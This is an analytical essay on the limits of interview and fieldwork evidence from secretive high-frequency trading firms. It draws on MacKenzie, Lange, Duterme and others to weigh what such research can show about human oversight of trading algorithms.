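# The limits of ethnographic evidence from secretive trading firms

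## What studies inside trading firms are and what they are asked to prove

For about the past fifteen years, sociologists and anthropologists have studied firms in which computer programs, rather than people, buy and sell shares, futures and other financial instruments. They interview the people who build and supervise these programs and, where a firm allows it, sit beside them while they work. Because few other outsiders get that close, the researchers' reports are unusually important evidence about human oversight, meaning people monitoring an automated system with the knowledge, authority and time to correct or stop it. How much the reports can prove depends a good deal on how the firms work and why they are so secretive.

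### What the programs do, and what remains for people

A trading algorithm is a program that decides on and sends buy and sell orders without a person approving each one. Some only carry out a person's decision. For example, when an investment fund wants to sell a large block of shares, an "execution algorithm" splits the order into small pieces that other traders will find harder to spot. Other algorithms also choose what to buy and sell. High-frequency trading (HFT) is fully automated, very fast trading, usually by specialised firms and in many small trades. According to the sociologist MacKenzie (2018), in *Material Signals*, most observers attribute about half of US share trading to HFT, though he adds that public data do not show whether a person or a program placed any given order. HFT firms are mostly small, young proprietary trading firms, or "prop shops", which trade with their own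 money and have no outside clients.

An exchange keeps an electronic "order book" for each share, listing the bids to buy and offers to sell that nobody has yet accepted. MacKenzie's example is a share with bids at $7.74 and offers at $7.75. Traders say that an order to buy at $7.75 "takes", because it trades at once against an existing offer, and that an order to buy at $7.74 "makes", because it has no matching offer and joins the book. Taking costs about a cent more per share, which an algorithm can recover only if the price is about to move. A "signal", a pattern in the incoming data that helps to predict prices, triggers the order. Suppose the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 index suddenly jumps in Chicago, while shares in a fund that tracks the index are still on offer in New Jersey at the old price. Taking algorithms rush to buy the shares, and the algorithms that posted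 the offers rush to cancel them. One of MacKenzie's interviewees told him in 2011 that reacting in five millionths of a second was quick enough, but by 2016 he put the limit at one millionth.

Nobody can approve orders at that speed. The fullest public description of what people do instead is a legal one, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the United Kingdom has kept in its own law. Before an algorithm goes live, someone designated by senior management must authorise it, and the firm must cap the prices, values and numbers of its orders. While it runs, the trader in charge and a separate risk function must both watch it in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of an event. An algorithm that responds in a millionth of a second could in principle react several million times before the alert appears. The regulation therefore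 also provides for automatic limits, which block outsized orders before they leave the firm. Another control, the "throttle", automatically disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee decides to switch it back on.

The last resort is the kill switch, a control that cancels a firm's outstanding orders and stops its trading. The regulation's term, "kill functionality", covers only the cancelling and leaves shutdown to a firm's continuity plans. The distinction matters because a firm that cancels its orders still holds the shares it has already bought.

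The division of labour is still changing. In June 2026 the University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026) announced a book of that name by the sociologist Christian Borch, on firms that no longer write strategies by hand but build machine-learning models to generate them. Even the designers find such models opaque, which makes the "knowledge" part of oversight harder in a way that an authorisation form cannot fix.

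### Why firms keep secrets

A trading idea can be very short. Lange (2016), in *Organizational Ignorance*, a study of high-frequency trading firms, quotes Ken Griffin, chief executive of the trading company Citadel, marvelling at "how many important ideas can be expressed in two sentences". The code that implements an idea is longer, but Lange notes that someone with access can download it in minutes.

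One way a rival can hurt a trading firm is by copying its strategy. If two firms react to the same signal, the faster one gets the stale offer and the slower one gets nothing. MacKenzie describes how a few firms lost an advantage when others gained access to equally fast equipment. In 2011 and 2012, these few firms had private microwave links from Chicago to New Jersey that were faster than any cable, and their taking algorithms profited at the expense of slower market makers. Rain knocked the links out, and trading conditions for everyone else measurably improved on rainy days. By the end of 2012, other firms could rent equally fast links, and both the advantage and the effect of rain disappeared.

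The other kind of damage comes from trading against the strategy. Lange recounts a case in which former Citadel traders knew how the company's algorithms would react to particular price moves. They placed orders they meant to cancel, creating an illusion of demand, and Citadel's programs responded by buying at a loss. This practice, called "spoofing", is illegal, but Lange focuses on the inside knowledge that made it possible.

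In 2011 one of MacKenzie's interviewees let slip that some firms did not wait for the Chicago exchange's general data feed to learn what was trading, but he refused to explain how, saying "not only would I lose my job, I might lose my legs too". The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2013 that the exchange often told a firm its own order had gone through a fraction of a second before the trade appeared in the feed, and the interviewee then confirmed the story. MacKenzie did not press people for such details, which traders call their "secret sauce". The web page of his later project, the University of Edinburgh's *A Material Sociology of High-Frequency Trading*, promises not to attribute anything to a participant or a firm without explicit permission.

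A trading firm can keep its strategy secret without hiding its kill switch, which is not part of that strategy. But describing a specific time a trader shut down an algorithm also reveals what the algorithm was doing, and a mistake the firm may not want to publicize. Researchers can therefore expect people at these firms to talk fairly freely about controls in general, but much less about the times someone needed them.

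### Ways of studying a closed firm

Ethnography is research based on spending time with people where they work, usually combined with interviews. Observation shows what people do while the researcher is there, whereas interviews record what they say about events, sometimes years past, that the researcher mostly did not see. Many interviews in this field are "semi-structured", meaning that the researcher follows a list of themes but lets the conversation depart from it. MacKenzie, who interviewed 194 market participants, 54 of them from HFT firms, found a fixed list of questions unworkable and describes something closer to conversation. He visited data centres and was often shown round offices, but he was not stationed in a firm. Lange spent between a few hours and six weeks in each of five firms, under restrictions on what she could see. *Why would you buy an electric car on Jetski Friday*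 (2021) rests on nine- and ten-hour days beside a single team of traders, supplemented by interviews and visits elsewhere, and calls this mixture fairly typical of research on people who are hard to reach.

Observation and interviews both have limits as evidence for oversight. Serious misbehaviour by an algorithm ought to be rare, so a researcher could easily spend six weeks in a trading room without seeing any. A trader with ten years' experience has probably seen some, but he decides how to describe it. Researchers usually respond by triangulating, which means checking a statement against other informants, documents or direct observation. MacKenzie compared what traders told him about their signals with what he heard from the companies that sell them communication links. Repeated interviews can also help. The blog inkdroid (2018) summarises the "scavenging" method of Nick Seaver, an anthropologist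 of algorithms. Some of his interviewees kept to the company line throughout, while others, often after several meetings, told him much more.

Researchers have changed where they do fieldwork as trading has moved. Until the mid-1990s, people made almost all US share trades by telephone or on trading floors, and a fieldworker could see and hear a market by standing in it, as Caitlin Zaloom did in Chicago's futures pits. Once trading moved to screens, researchers turned to bank trading rooms. In work from 2004 that Lange reviews, Daniel Beunza and David Stark showed that arbitrage traders supplemented their models with cues from the people around them. Researchers then began to study trading programs. MacKenzie (2016), in *A Material Political Economy*, gave the first detailed history of a single HFT firm, Automated Trading Desk, and a special journal issue that year brought together fieldwork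 from HFT firms and a brokerage. The trades themselves now take place among servers in a few New Jersey buildings with hardly anyone inside, so a fieldworker in a trading firm observes people watching screens.

*Cultures of High-frequency Trading*, by the special issue's editors Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert (2016), justifies studying these firms ethnographically on the grounds that most research on high-frequency trading comes from economists who model the trades on one exchange, and that such data leave out how people make sense of what the programs do. The same strange pattern of orders can look like manipulation to one participant, predation to another and a plain error to a third. The editors also ask who is responsible for an act that a program carries out in a place the trader cannot enter, which price data cannot settle. Hardin and Rottinghaus criticize scholars in this tradition for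 taking on financiers' beliefs without enough critical distance. Lange and colleagues reply that spending time with people does not mean embracing their views, and that good description is itself a form of criticism.

Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert later conceded, in *On studying algorithms ethnographically* (2019), that algorithms are "objects of ignorance" that jeopardize the categories and methods of traditional ethnography. *The Stack Inversion* criticizes scholars for focusing too much on the algorithm, which is only one layer of a trading system whose parts depend on one another. This matters in practice because a data feed or gateway may cause a runaway order while the trader is examining the strategy.

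These are good reasons to study trading firms from the inside, but they concern meaning, judgement and responsibility, not whether oversight works.

### Four things that one sentence can claim

A manager might well tell a visiting sociologist that staff can stop a misbehaving algorithm, and that claim could be true or false in four different senses.

A study may be asked to prove an *existence* claim, that the firm has a control that stops algorithms and somebody can operate it. This is the easiest kind of claim to support. A document, a demonstration or one well-placed informant may be enough for one firm, and the law creates a presumption that every firm it covers has such a control. A visitor who looks for a single button may still miss it. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can use a mixture of procedures and switches, provided that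 a single decision can pull all of its orders at once. Official inspectors are better placed than visiting researchers to check. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority read the self-assessments of ten proprietary trading firms, requested data and held meetings. It concluded that all ten had adequate automatic checks on orders before they reached the market.

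A *practice* claim goes further. It is that when an algorithm misbehaves, someone notices, decides that this is misbehaviour and acts. The rulebook is a poor guide to whether this happens. European law requires risk and compliance staff to have the knowledge and authority to challenge traders, but compliance staff at some of the firms the FCA reviewed had a weak understanding of the controls. To support a practice claim, a researcher needs to watch people handle alerts or collect detailed accounts of particular incidents from more than one person involved, ideally with access to the firm's logs. Fieldwork has most to offer here, because observers can watch people judge whether an odd pattern is a fault, or put off judging it.

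Any statement about how often staff step in is a *frequency* claim. It needs a numerator, the number of times staff stopped an algorithm, and a denominator, the number of times they should have. To apply to the whole industry, it also needs a representative sample. MacKenzie acknowledges that he could not draw one, because no list of high-frequency traders exists. He began with names from the trade press and people he met at industry meetings, then followed introductions, so "most interviewees said" describes only the people he interviewed. Regulators can count, at least in principle, but they publish little. The FCA's review mainly uses "some", "many" and "most" to describe how many firms did something. An exact figure came out only through a freedom-of-information request. The FCA's response, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), states that the regulator had used attestations,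 a tool for making sure that firms fix weaknesses, with two firms. Neither document reports how often anyone at the ten firms had halted an algorithm.

The last claim, the *effect* claim, is that the ability to stop algorithms prevents harm. Testing it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, using either similar incidents with and without an intervention or records timed finely enough to show how much of the loss came before someone acted. A firm may have avoided disasters because of its staff, its automatic limits, its cautious strategies or luck, and a visitor to that one firm cannot tell these apart. In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) drew on documents, 189 interviews and fieldwork at one firm. They argue that automated markets are prone to large accidents because their parts interact in complex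 ways and pass trouble on quickly. They "suggest" that trading firms could curb some of the risk by borrowing ideas from research on high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with few accidents. The tentative wording is appropriate because such material does not measure how many accidents were avoided.

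## Interviews with traders, and what watching a bank desk added

Much of the material behind Min and Borch's suggestion came from interviews, as it does in most research on firms that trade by algorithm. The best-known interviews are the 358 that Donald MacKenzie conducted with 337 people for his history of high-frequency trading, *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021). He began in 2010, the year after a front-page story in the *New York Times* brought the business to public attention.

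Only 86 of the 337 interviewees had founded or worked for HFT firms. Another 87 came from exchanges, clearing houses and other trading venues, and the rest included brokers, regulators, manual traders and suppliers of communication links. MacKenzie interviewed such a wide range of people because he came to see that what HFT firms can do depends on the rules and equipment of the exchanges. Exchange staff also had less to hide, and he seldom needed to interview them twice.

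### How MacKenzie found people and checked their stories

Edinburgh, where MacKenzie teaches, has no HFT firms, so he travelled to the four main centres of the business: Chicago, New York, London and Amsterdam. His history of Automated Trading Desk (ATD) shows how one introduction led to the next. Someone who had worked for Island, an electronic venue for trading shares, led him to a former ATD employee. That employee put him in touch with ATD's co-founder, David Whitcomb, who introduced another early employee, whom MacKenzie interviewed over nearly two full days. Introductions give a researcher access, but people tend to introduce those they still get on with.

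MacKenzie thinks he almost certainly spoke to too many senior people. They are easier to identify, and younger employees have more reason to be wary of outsiders. At least one leading HFT firm forbids its staff to talk to outsiders about their work. Halfway through, he also noticed that he had met mostly specialists in market making, which means continuously offering both to buy and to sell, and he only partly corrected this. In a history of the industry, relying on senior sources is a tolerable flaw, perhaps even an advantage, since founders remember the beginnings. It is a bigger problem in a study of oversight, because a founder can say what the rule is, but the person who was trading may be a junior employee forbidden to talk about it.

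MacKenzie interviewed 22 of the 86 HFT practitioners more than once, and one of them nine times. In first interviews, people often gave a somewhat idealised account of what they did, and he often lacked the technical knowledge to ask better questions. Further meetings helped with both problems. Some techniques are common knowledge because traders change firms and firms pick up ideas from the job candidates they interview. He gradually learned which techniques these were and could ask about them without seeming to pry. Even so, only one person volunteered real detail about how his algorithms analysed an order book, and he did so at their last meeting, when his trading group was closing down. MacKenzie interviewed the other 64 practitioners only once, so their accounts may be somewhat idealised.

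Accounts also conflict, especially between competitors. Tom Duterme, a sociologist at ICHEC Brussels Management School who has done fieldwork among traders, writes in *Be their guest, not their confidant* that MacKenzie then looks for a third person outside the rivalry. Where he can, MacKenzie also looks for evidence that does not depend on anybody's word. When traders told him that their algorithms watch the futures market to predict share prices, he could turn to economists, who had found in price data that futures do tend to move first. He could also compare published accounts with interviews. Michael Lewis reported in *Flash Boys* that HFT firms paid $176,000 a month for the fastest fibres in a new cable from Chicago to New Jersey. A former high-frequency trader confirmed the figure in print, and one of MacKenzie's interviewees added that customers had to sign a five-year contract.

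Sometimes an interviewee's account cannot be corroborated. In the early 2000s a Chicago firm pieced together stretches of existing cable into a fast route to New Jersey, which traders came to call "the gold line". One interviewee told MacKenzie that it roughly followed Interstate 80, but others who had worked for the firm at the time either did not know the route or would not reveal it. MacKenzie calls the account plausible and the exact route unclear, so readers can judge how far to rely on it.

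Documents helped MacKenzie most with the history of Automated Trading Desk, where he was asking about events more than twenty years old. People forget details, and they may want to make their old firm look good. MacKenzie got from Whitcomb the letters Whitcomb had written to the firm's shareholders, most of whom were friends, relatives or employees. The letters were private and frank about the firm's difficulties, and they recorded dates, profits and losses that nobody could have recalled reliably. For the book, MacKenzie also used the trade press, official archives and the autobiographies of four people who appear in it.

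Other researchers cannot repeat MacKenzie's checks or see which answers he discounted and why. *Metadata for a Material Sociology of High-Frequency Trading, 2018-2022* (MacKenzie, 2023), his UK Data Service record for the later part of the research, contains no files because he had promised interviewees not to share transcripts or notes outside the project team. Without that promise, many people would probably have refused to talk.

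These methods suit events and technology. The laying of a cable has a date, leaves contracts and physical traces, and affects competitors who may give a different account. Daily supervision leaves much less evidence to check an interview against. If a trader says he goes through the overnight alerts every morning, no rival will contradict him, the trade press will not report it and nothing will show up in market prices. A researcher could check the claim by asking a colleague, reading the firm's logs or arriving early enough to watch. MacKenzie seldom spent long in trading rooms, but he sometimes learned things on his visits that he had not learned from interviews. When he returned to one HFT firm, he noticed that its large trading room, full on his first visit, was much emptier. The firm went out of business about a year later.

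MacKenzie was asking how algorithms predict prices, and he touches on supervision only in passing. He writes that people at HFT firms sometimes adjust an algorithm's settings during the trading day, though less often than in the early years. This is a useful report of practice, but he gives no numbers. He also found that some firms keep their trading teams strictly apart. One played white noise between rows of desks so that teams could not overhear each other, and another hung white curtains across its trading room. An employee of such a firm who describes how "we" supervise algorithms can vouch only for their own team.

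### Fourteen people on the danger of a crash

The UK government's Foresight programme commissioned a smaller set of interviews for its project on the future of computer trading. Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra (2012) carried them out for *Structured interviews of computer-based traders*. All three came from the same sociological tradition as MacKenzie and had written with him. They approached more than 60 people and interviewed 14 of them between October and December 2011. Most of the 14 held senior positions at funds, banks or trading venues. The interviews lasted from 46 minutes to two and a half hours, and the three researchers analysed the transcripts together.

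They asked about the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The interviewees did not see such a crash as an immediate danger in Europe. The head of a small fund called it "not something that can happen in Europe". He said that since 2002 or 2003 European exchanges had switched from normal trading to an auction whenever a price moved past a set threshold, which gave people several minutes to work out what was going on. Others pointed to differences in market rules.

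This argument may be a good one, but Beunza and colleagues' interviews could establish only that senior people in the industry found it convincing in late 2011. To estimate the risk, the researchers would have needed to know how often prices had crossed the thresholds, how the auctions had worked under stress and how many near misses there had been. The 14 interviewees' agreement also doesn't amount to 14 separate measurements, because they relied on small circles of trusted friends and former colleagues. The researchers speculate that such ties make traders' knowledge more alike, so that they may all react in the same way in a crisis.

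The interviewees also had reasons to be reassuring. Almost all of them brought up the public debate about high-frequency trading, many asked what the interviews were for, and people in the industry seemed to feel under attack. European share indices dropped suddenly in May 2022 after a Citigroup trader entered a mistaken order. That hardly refutes people who had denied an *immediate* danger more than ten years earlier, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that a crash could not happen.

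The interviews are more informative where people describe their work. A senior manager at an electronic market-making firm said that its traders had become "anti-traders". The systems normally traded by themselves, and when something failed or the market behaved oddly, the trader's job was to "wind down the position until we figure out what's going on". This goes beyond a kill switch because it includes closing the position the firm already holds. Another interviewee said that traders constantly adjust the settings, which fits MacKenzie's remark that people used to adjust them more often.

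It is less clear who stops the algorithm. Beunza and colleagues report that when the market no longer fits the model, "the algorithm is stopped". Yet the manager of a quantitative fund told them of a model that detects a sharp price move, lowers its confidence in its forecasts and sells its holdings, apparently without human intervention. He also said that when market data arrive late, "you have to shut that down", which suggests that a person does it. "The algorithm is stopped" could describe either case. The difference matters for human oversight, and a follow-up question would have clarified it.

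Only one interviewee came close to saying how often failures happened. He said that one of the outside parties his fund relied on for trading had some kind of technical failure several times a month. That rough count covers only outside failures, and does not show how often his own algorithms went wrong or what his staff did about it.

The most revealing evidence in the study may be a story that an executive at a trading venue told as an example of the industry's good communication. His staff had a problem with their data and phoned the venue's members to warn them. One member was glad of the call because somebody there had accidentally turned off an automatic protection mechanism across all of its markets. The story does show good communication, but it also shows that a safeguard could be off by mistake. It is better evidence than a general assurance because the executive had no obvious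 reason to invent it and it does not make anyone's controls look good. However, he was repeating what someone else had told him, and the study does not record how long the mechanism had been off or whether anyone had noticed before the call.

Beunza and colleagues end by cautioning that, for all of these findings, they had to rely on what interviewees told them instead of observing them, and that they studied only one point in time.

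### What the bank's traders left out

Duterme thinks that such caveats do not go far enough. He thinks conflicts between rivals are the easiest weakness of interviews to fix, because a rival has a motive to contradict the first account. He identifies three kinds of material that further interviews will not bring out: the inadmissible (things people do not want to say), the unconscious (things they no longer notice) and the unspeakable (things that cannot be put into words).

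Duterme's main example of the inadmissible comes from a Belgian bank. After the financial crisis of 2008, Belgium banned its banks from proprietary trading, and their traders' job was then only to carry out clients' orders. If Ikea wants to exchange 40 million euros for Swedish kronor, a salesperson passes the request to a trader, who buys the kronor and sells them to Ikea at a slightly higher price. In interviews, most traders complained that the new rules were a straitjacket. One told him, "All we do now is execute client orders."

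Duterme then spent an afternoon at the desk of an experienced currency trader and noticed him placing many buy orders that no salesperson had requested. When Duterme asked which client they were for, the trader replied that there was no client, but the currency was cheap and one had to take advantage. He said this was acceptable within certain limits, and that when inspectors from the central bank came with questions, "we always find something to say", for instance that the desk was expecting a client's request.

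One afternoon of observation showed that the general statement was false for that desk, but not how common the practice was, even within the bank. Duterme does not establish that the orders were illegal either. The trader spoke of limits, and a currency dealer may have good reason to buy ahead of a request that he expects, though this also makes it a convenient explanation. The orders were also placed by a person, so the parallel with supervising algorithms is only an analogy. Still, a trading firm might find similar things inadmissible, such as a limit that someone raised to keep a profitable strategy running or an alarm that a tired trader switched off.

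Interviewing a third person would not have helped much. Competing traders may disagree about who invented a technique, but they share an interest in keeping quiet about something that would embarrass them all. By the trader's account, official inspectors did not necessarily do better, because they asked for explanations and he had one ready. An inspector who matched the time of each order against the salespeople's requests might have found what Duterme found. Of the kinds of evidence the FCA gathered for its review, the data would matter most for a practice like this.

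Observation alone was not enough. A currency order looks the same on the screen whether or not it is for a client, and Duterme learned the difference by asking when the trader could hardly deny what he was doing. He recommends combining observation and questions in this way, which the French sociologist Stéphane Beaud called the "ethnographic interview". It also helped him discuss pay, another subject that people in finance avoid. He pointed to a number on a trader's screen and learned that it was the trader's running profit or loss, which led them to talk about the annual bonus that depended on it.

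Duterme's example of the unconscious is the Bloomberg Terminal, a computer system through which financial firms receive prices, news and messages. When he asked traders and asset managers which channels of information they used, they mentioned central bank announcements, company reports and US unemployment figures. They did not mention the Terminal, which delivered all of this to them already formatted and to some extent interpreted. He could not have missed it after eight hours in the trading room, because its windows filled everybody's screens.

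Better questions might have solved this. An interviewer who knows about the Terminal can ask what is on the screen, and MacKenzie's repeated interviews show how a researcher learns about such things. One Foresight interviewee mentioned Bloomberg unprompted when he described the Flash Crash. He said that two traders had shouted, and that in such moments the Bloomberg chat windows would light up with people asking what had happened. He was describing a particular evening, while Duterme's informants were talking about information in general. People seem to recall their tools better when they are telling a story in which the tools played a part.

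This matters for oversight because people supervise an algorithm through a screen. If asked how they would know the algorithm was misbehaving, traders might well say they would see unusual losses or a flood of orders. They might not think to mention that somebody else chose which figures the screen displays and when a number turns red. If that person chose badly, even an attentive trader could miss the problem.

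The unspeakable is the hardest of the three to define. Duterme borrows from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished signs that resemble their object, such as a drawing of a fox; signs that bear its mark, such as a fox's paw print; and signs that refer to it by convention, such as the word "fox". An interview consists of words, whereas a trading room is full of changing numbers, flashing arrows and warning signals. In earlier fieldwork, Duterme found that traders read a movement in a share index differently depending on the situation, sometimes as a picture of the whole market and sometimes as the trace of one trader, such as a spoofer.

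A visitor can record that an arrow flashed and that the trader sat up, but has to ask what the trader took it to mean, and the answer comes in words. The man who described the lit-up chat windows did put a visual cue into words. Still, if experienced staff recognise trouble partly by the look of a screen, they will convey less than they know in interviews, and a firm that replaced them, relying on a written procedure, might lose something that the procedure left out. One Foresight interviewee, a broker who did not use computer-based trading himself, believed that traders were already losing such instincts, though he had an obvious interest in thinking so.

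### The wider dispute over interviews

Duterme wrote his article to complain that finance researchers seldom observe the people they study. He cites the geographer Dariusz Wójcik's review of 449 articles published between 2001 and 2020 in financial geography, which studies where financial activity takes place and how those places depend on one another. Participant observation, in which the researcher joins in the daily life of the people studied, was the main method in ten of the articles and a secondary method in another ten, together about 4 per cent. Half of the qualitative studies relied mainly on interviews. The review does not cover sociology or anthropology, where most fieldwork on trading rooms appears, so the share for research on traders may well be higher.

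Duterme attributes the decline in the sociology of finance partly to fashion. After MacKenzie's success, scholars turned to the history of models, indices and other devices, which they could study through documents and interviews. He concedes that observers can come to see the industry as its managers do. He says less about the simplest reason, which is that a firm can spare an hour for an interview much more easily than let a stranger sit in its trading room.

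Sociologists who don't study finance have had the same argument. In *Talk Is Cheap*, Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan (2014) accused many of their colleagues of an "attitudinal fallacy", the mistake of inferring how people behave in particular situations from what they say in interviews and surveys. They argued that people work out what to do together and on the spot, so researchers who want to explain behaviour should observe it. The classic example of people saying one thing and doing another is from the 1930s, when the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple and visited about 250 hotels and restaurants, only one of which turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90 per cent of those that answered said no.

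Stephen Vaisey defended interviews in the same journal, replying that reported attitudes often predict behaviour and that sociologists need many methods. Michèle Lamont and Ann Swidler, writing elsewhere in 2014, objected to ranking the methods at all. Interviewers can learn how people see themselves, what they feel and what they imagine, and they can compare people from many settings, while a fieldworker usually gets to know only one. Critics also pointed out long ago that, in LaPiere's study, the person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the reception desk.

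If a senior manager at a trading firm tells a researcher, "we always watch the algorithms", Jerolmack and Khan would have good reason to treat this as a statement about the firm's rules, or about how the manager likes to think of the firm. Whether anybody watches depends on things an interviewer cannot see. Two traders may each assume that the other is looking, and someone who has seen forty false alarms that morning may well dismiss the next without reading it. As with LaPiere's letters, the manager who answers is probably not the person at the desk.

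Interviews have some advantages over observation. An interviewer can ask people at twenty firms the same question, and can ask about an incident three years ago that no fieldworker saw. Even a manager who exaggerates how closely the firm watches its algorithms shows that he thinks it unacceptable to leave one unattended, which is evidence of the industry's standards. Observers also affect what they observe, and a trader will probably watch the screen more closely when a sociologist is sitting nearby. MacKenzie found less shouting and swearing in HFT firms than there used to be on bank trading floors, and wondered whether his presence was the reason, though his interviewees said it was not.

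Much depends on how the interviewer follows up. Beunza and colleagues used good follow-up questions, asking whether the interviewee had experienced an event like the Flash Crash in the past two years and, if so, what had happened, what he had done and what he had learned. The man who remembered the shouting added that the friends he would normally have phoned were probably not at their desks, because it was already evening in London. He was not talking about supervision, and his friends may have had no algorithms running. But his remark raises the question of who was watching at that hour, which the manager could answer.

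A fieldworker could stay late to check whether someone is always watching a running algorithm, but would learn about only one evening at one firm. Even Lange never stayed at one firm for longer than six weeks. Seeing an algorithm run unattended once would disprove the claim, but a fieldworker who never saw this would have evidence only for the hours of the visit. To cover the other hours, a researcher would need the firm's own records of when alerts sounded and how long someone took to respond.

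## Five high-frequency trading firms that admitted a sociologist

Ann-Christina Lange spent at most six weeks in any of her five firms. This was a long stay for an outsider in high-frequency trading but a short one for an ethnographer. *The Developments in Ethnographic Studies of Organizing* (O'Doherty and Neyland, 2019) gives a year of full-time fieldwork as the norm. Lange kept research diaries and conducted 82 interviews with traders and with compliance officers, lawyers and technology suppliers who worked on protecting firms' information.

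Lange studied how firms stop people from copying their strategies and how this affects the people who work there, not how firms supervise their algorithms. She chose her interviewees to answer that question, and her focus probably led them to offer secrecy as the first explanation for anything puzzling.

### What the firms kept out of sight

The first firm Lange visited occupied a loft near Wall Street that looked to her more like a construction site than a trading company. The room was calm, and a few traders joked and discussed the latest lawsuits. Once she began her interviews, she found it hard to work out what anybody was doing. Most traders worked alone, some with walls between their desks, and most had put filters on their screens so that only a person directly in front could read the code. Traders rarely showed her their desks. At least in the beginning, she could not watch during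 the busiest hours, usually before noon, or look at the displays that showed the algorithms running.

These gaps are serious for a study of oversight, because people have most to supervise when trading is busiest and presumably rely on those displays to do it. If a trader had halted a misbehaving algorithm at half past ten one morning in the early weeks, Lange would probably have missed it. She doesn't describe anyone halting an algorithm at any time, but she wasn't looking for such events, so the omission is weak evidence that none happened.

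Lange sat in on internal meetings, training sessions and recruitment interviews. She admits that she could present only what she heard and saw, and that this was partly what people wanted her to hear and see.

Lange also signed a confidentiality agreement, whose terms she does not describe. To keep the traders anonymous, she wrote a composite account, which combines several firms so that readers cannot identify any of them. This makes it easier for people to speak frankly, because their remarks cannot be traced back to them, but it also means that nobody can contradict the account. A firm that recognised a mistake could not object that it works differently, because Lange never claims that any one firm works as she describes.

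Readers can't tell which observations come from the same firm. One chief executive told Lange that he could "silo" his employees with passes that limited which code each of them could open. Another man told her that he would not understand his own system if he looked inside it. Perhaps the second man worked for the first, or perhaps their firms had nothing in common. The six-week visit may also have supplied far more of the material than the other four firms put together. *The noisy motions of instruments*, Lange's chapter on the same industry, uses 50 interviews and observations from one New York firm near Wall Street. That may be the firm in the loft, but readers can't check.

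### "That I don't know"

Lange found that she understood the traders best by questioning them at their desks while they traded, the combination of watching and asking that Duterme recommends. Their most common answer to many of her questions was "That I don't know." At first she suspected that they knew but were not allowed to tell her, or did not want to.

A lawyer who advised high-frequency trading firms on protecting their information gave her another explanation, that the traders might really not know. He said a team usually consists of a trader, a programmer and a developer. The trader thinks of a strategy and turns it into a formula, which the developers turn into code. A separate "risk and capital" team limits the prices at which the program can send orders, catches typing errors such as $1 for $1,000, and decides how large a loss should stop the system.

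Firms differ in how much of their code each person can read. In what the lawyer called the "horizontal" model, everyone in the team can read all of it. This creates "multiple points of exit for intellectual property", a risk firms accept only if the strategy is complicated enough that a rival would struggle to use it. The fastest firms run short, simple programs that are easy to copy, so they mostly prefer a "vertical" model, in which developers may work for several traders and see only fragments of each strategy. One trader compared this to doing a jigsaw without the picture. Some firms combine the two models, and others let people see more of the code the longer they stay.

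When Lange put this to the traders, one agreed. "I know in theory what should be in there," he said of the software, but he added that he wouldn't know how to code it or recognise what he found if he looked inside. A partner in a company that ran technology for such firms told her that "in some cases the head of trading doesn't know what that algo is doing". Lange concluded that most of the traders she interviewed did not know all the code and strategies she had assumed they had developed themselves.

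### Did the traders know?

The traders may instead have known and kept quiet, as Lange first suspected. The lawyer, who was not at the desks when they answered her, was describing how firms usually organise themselves, and he advised firms on this kind of secrecy. That the trader agreed is better evidence, but Lange had raised the subject herself, and "I don't know the code" is a convenient reply for anyone who would rather not discuss it. The confidentiality agreement may have kept Lange from passing on what she heard, but the trader still had duties to his employer, and his colleagues could still notice that he was talking.

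Lange provides the strongest evidence that at least one trader knew more than he had shown. Near the end of a long visit, she asked a trader she knew fairly well whether she could watch him work. He agreed, but wanted to turn off the screen showing his code first. When she said she couldn't read code anyway, he replied that he knew that, but "I don't want anyone to see that I showed you the codes". Some time later she met him in the trading room after everyone else had gone home. This time, evidently because they were alone, he let her see the code and explained in great detail how he had built the system.

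The screen filters also suggest that traders had at least fragments of code in front of them, since otherwise there would have been nothing to hide.

The traders may also have been wary of their own bosses. One chief executive invited Lange to his home, asked her to switch off her recorder and asked what she had learned from his traders. He said they would never reveal their intentions to him. She discussed some of her observations with him, then worried that the traders would find out. Any traders who guessed that he might ask her had good reason to tell her as little as possible.

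Other evidence supports the lawyer. Lange watched a group of traders interview a programmer for a job. They asked him whom he was coding for, what types of order his employer used and how long it held its positions. He answered some of the questions. He said he had "knitted together the whole system" but "I can't read all the code". This may well have been true, since a job candidate wants to seem competent, but he may also have been protecting his employer's secrets. The head of algorithmic trading later told Lange that candidates will "tell you as much as they are comfortable with". People interviewed by sociologists presumably do the same.

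Lange has better evidence for some gaps in the traders' knowledge than for others. She saw that they were cut off from each other, so it is easy to believe that they did not know their neighbours' strategies. It is plausible that they could not read all the code of their own systems, but the evidence for this is mostly what people told her. She has much less evidence that they did not understand their own strategies. The man who would not have recognised the code still knew "in theory" what it should do. In her chapter, traders explain how they profit from gaps between prices on different exchanges, and one says that his first job in the business was to build a program to detect large orders that banks were hiding by splitting them up. These men may have worked in horizontal teams, but the reader cannot tell from the composite account.

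A researcher with more access could settle much of this. A firm that uses passes to control who can open which code probably keeps records of each person's permissions, which would show what a trader was able to read.

The pattern of answers would also help distinguish secrecy from ignorance. Traders who are keeping secrets should say "I don't know" mostly about things that are worth money, and less often in private or after leaving the firm. Traders who really don't know should say it about any part of the program that somebody else wrote, including dull parts such as how it handles a lost connection, and should keep saying it after hours. Lange's conversation in the empty trading room suggests secrecy, but it is only one conversation.

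The most useful test for oversight would be to show a trader the records of something odd his algorithm had done, ask him to explain it, and compare his answer with the developer's.

### What a trader needs to know to step in

Even if Lange was right that many traders cannot read the code of the programs they run, a trader who sees his losses mounting can switch the program off without knowing why it is losing money.

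It is harder to decide whether anything is wrong. Suppose an algorithm starts buying the same share repeatedly. The trader knows that his strategy should not normally do this, but he can't tell whether the fault is in the price data, the signal or the code that sends orders. The developer who wrote that code can see that it is sending orders correctly, but has never seen the strategy and doesn't know that there should be fewer orders. The risk team knows only that the loss has not reached its limit. Any of them might be able to stop the program, but each has a reason to wait for somebody else.

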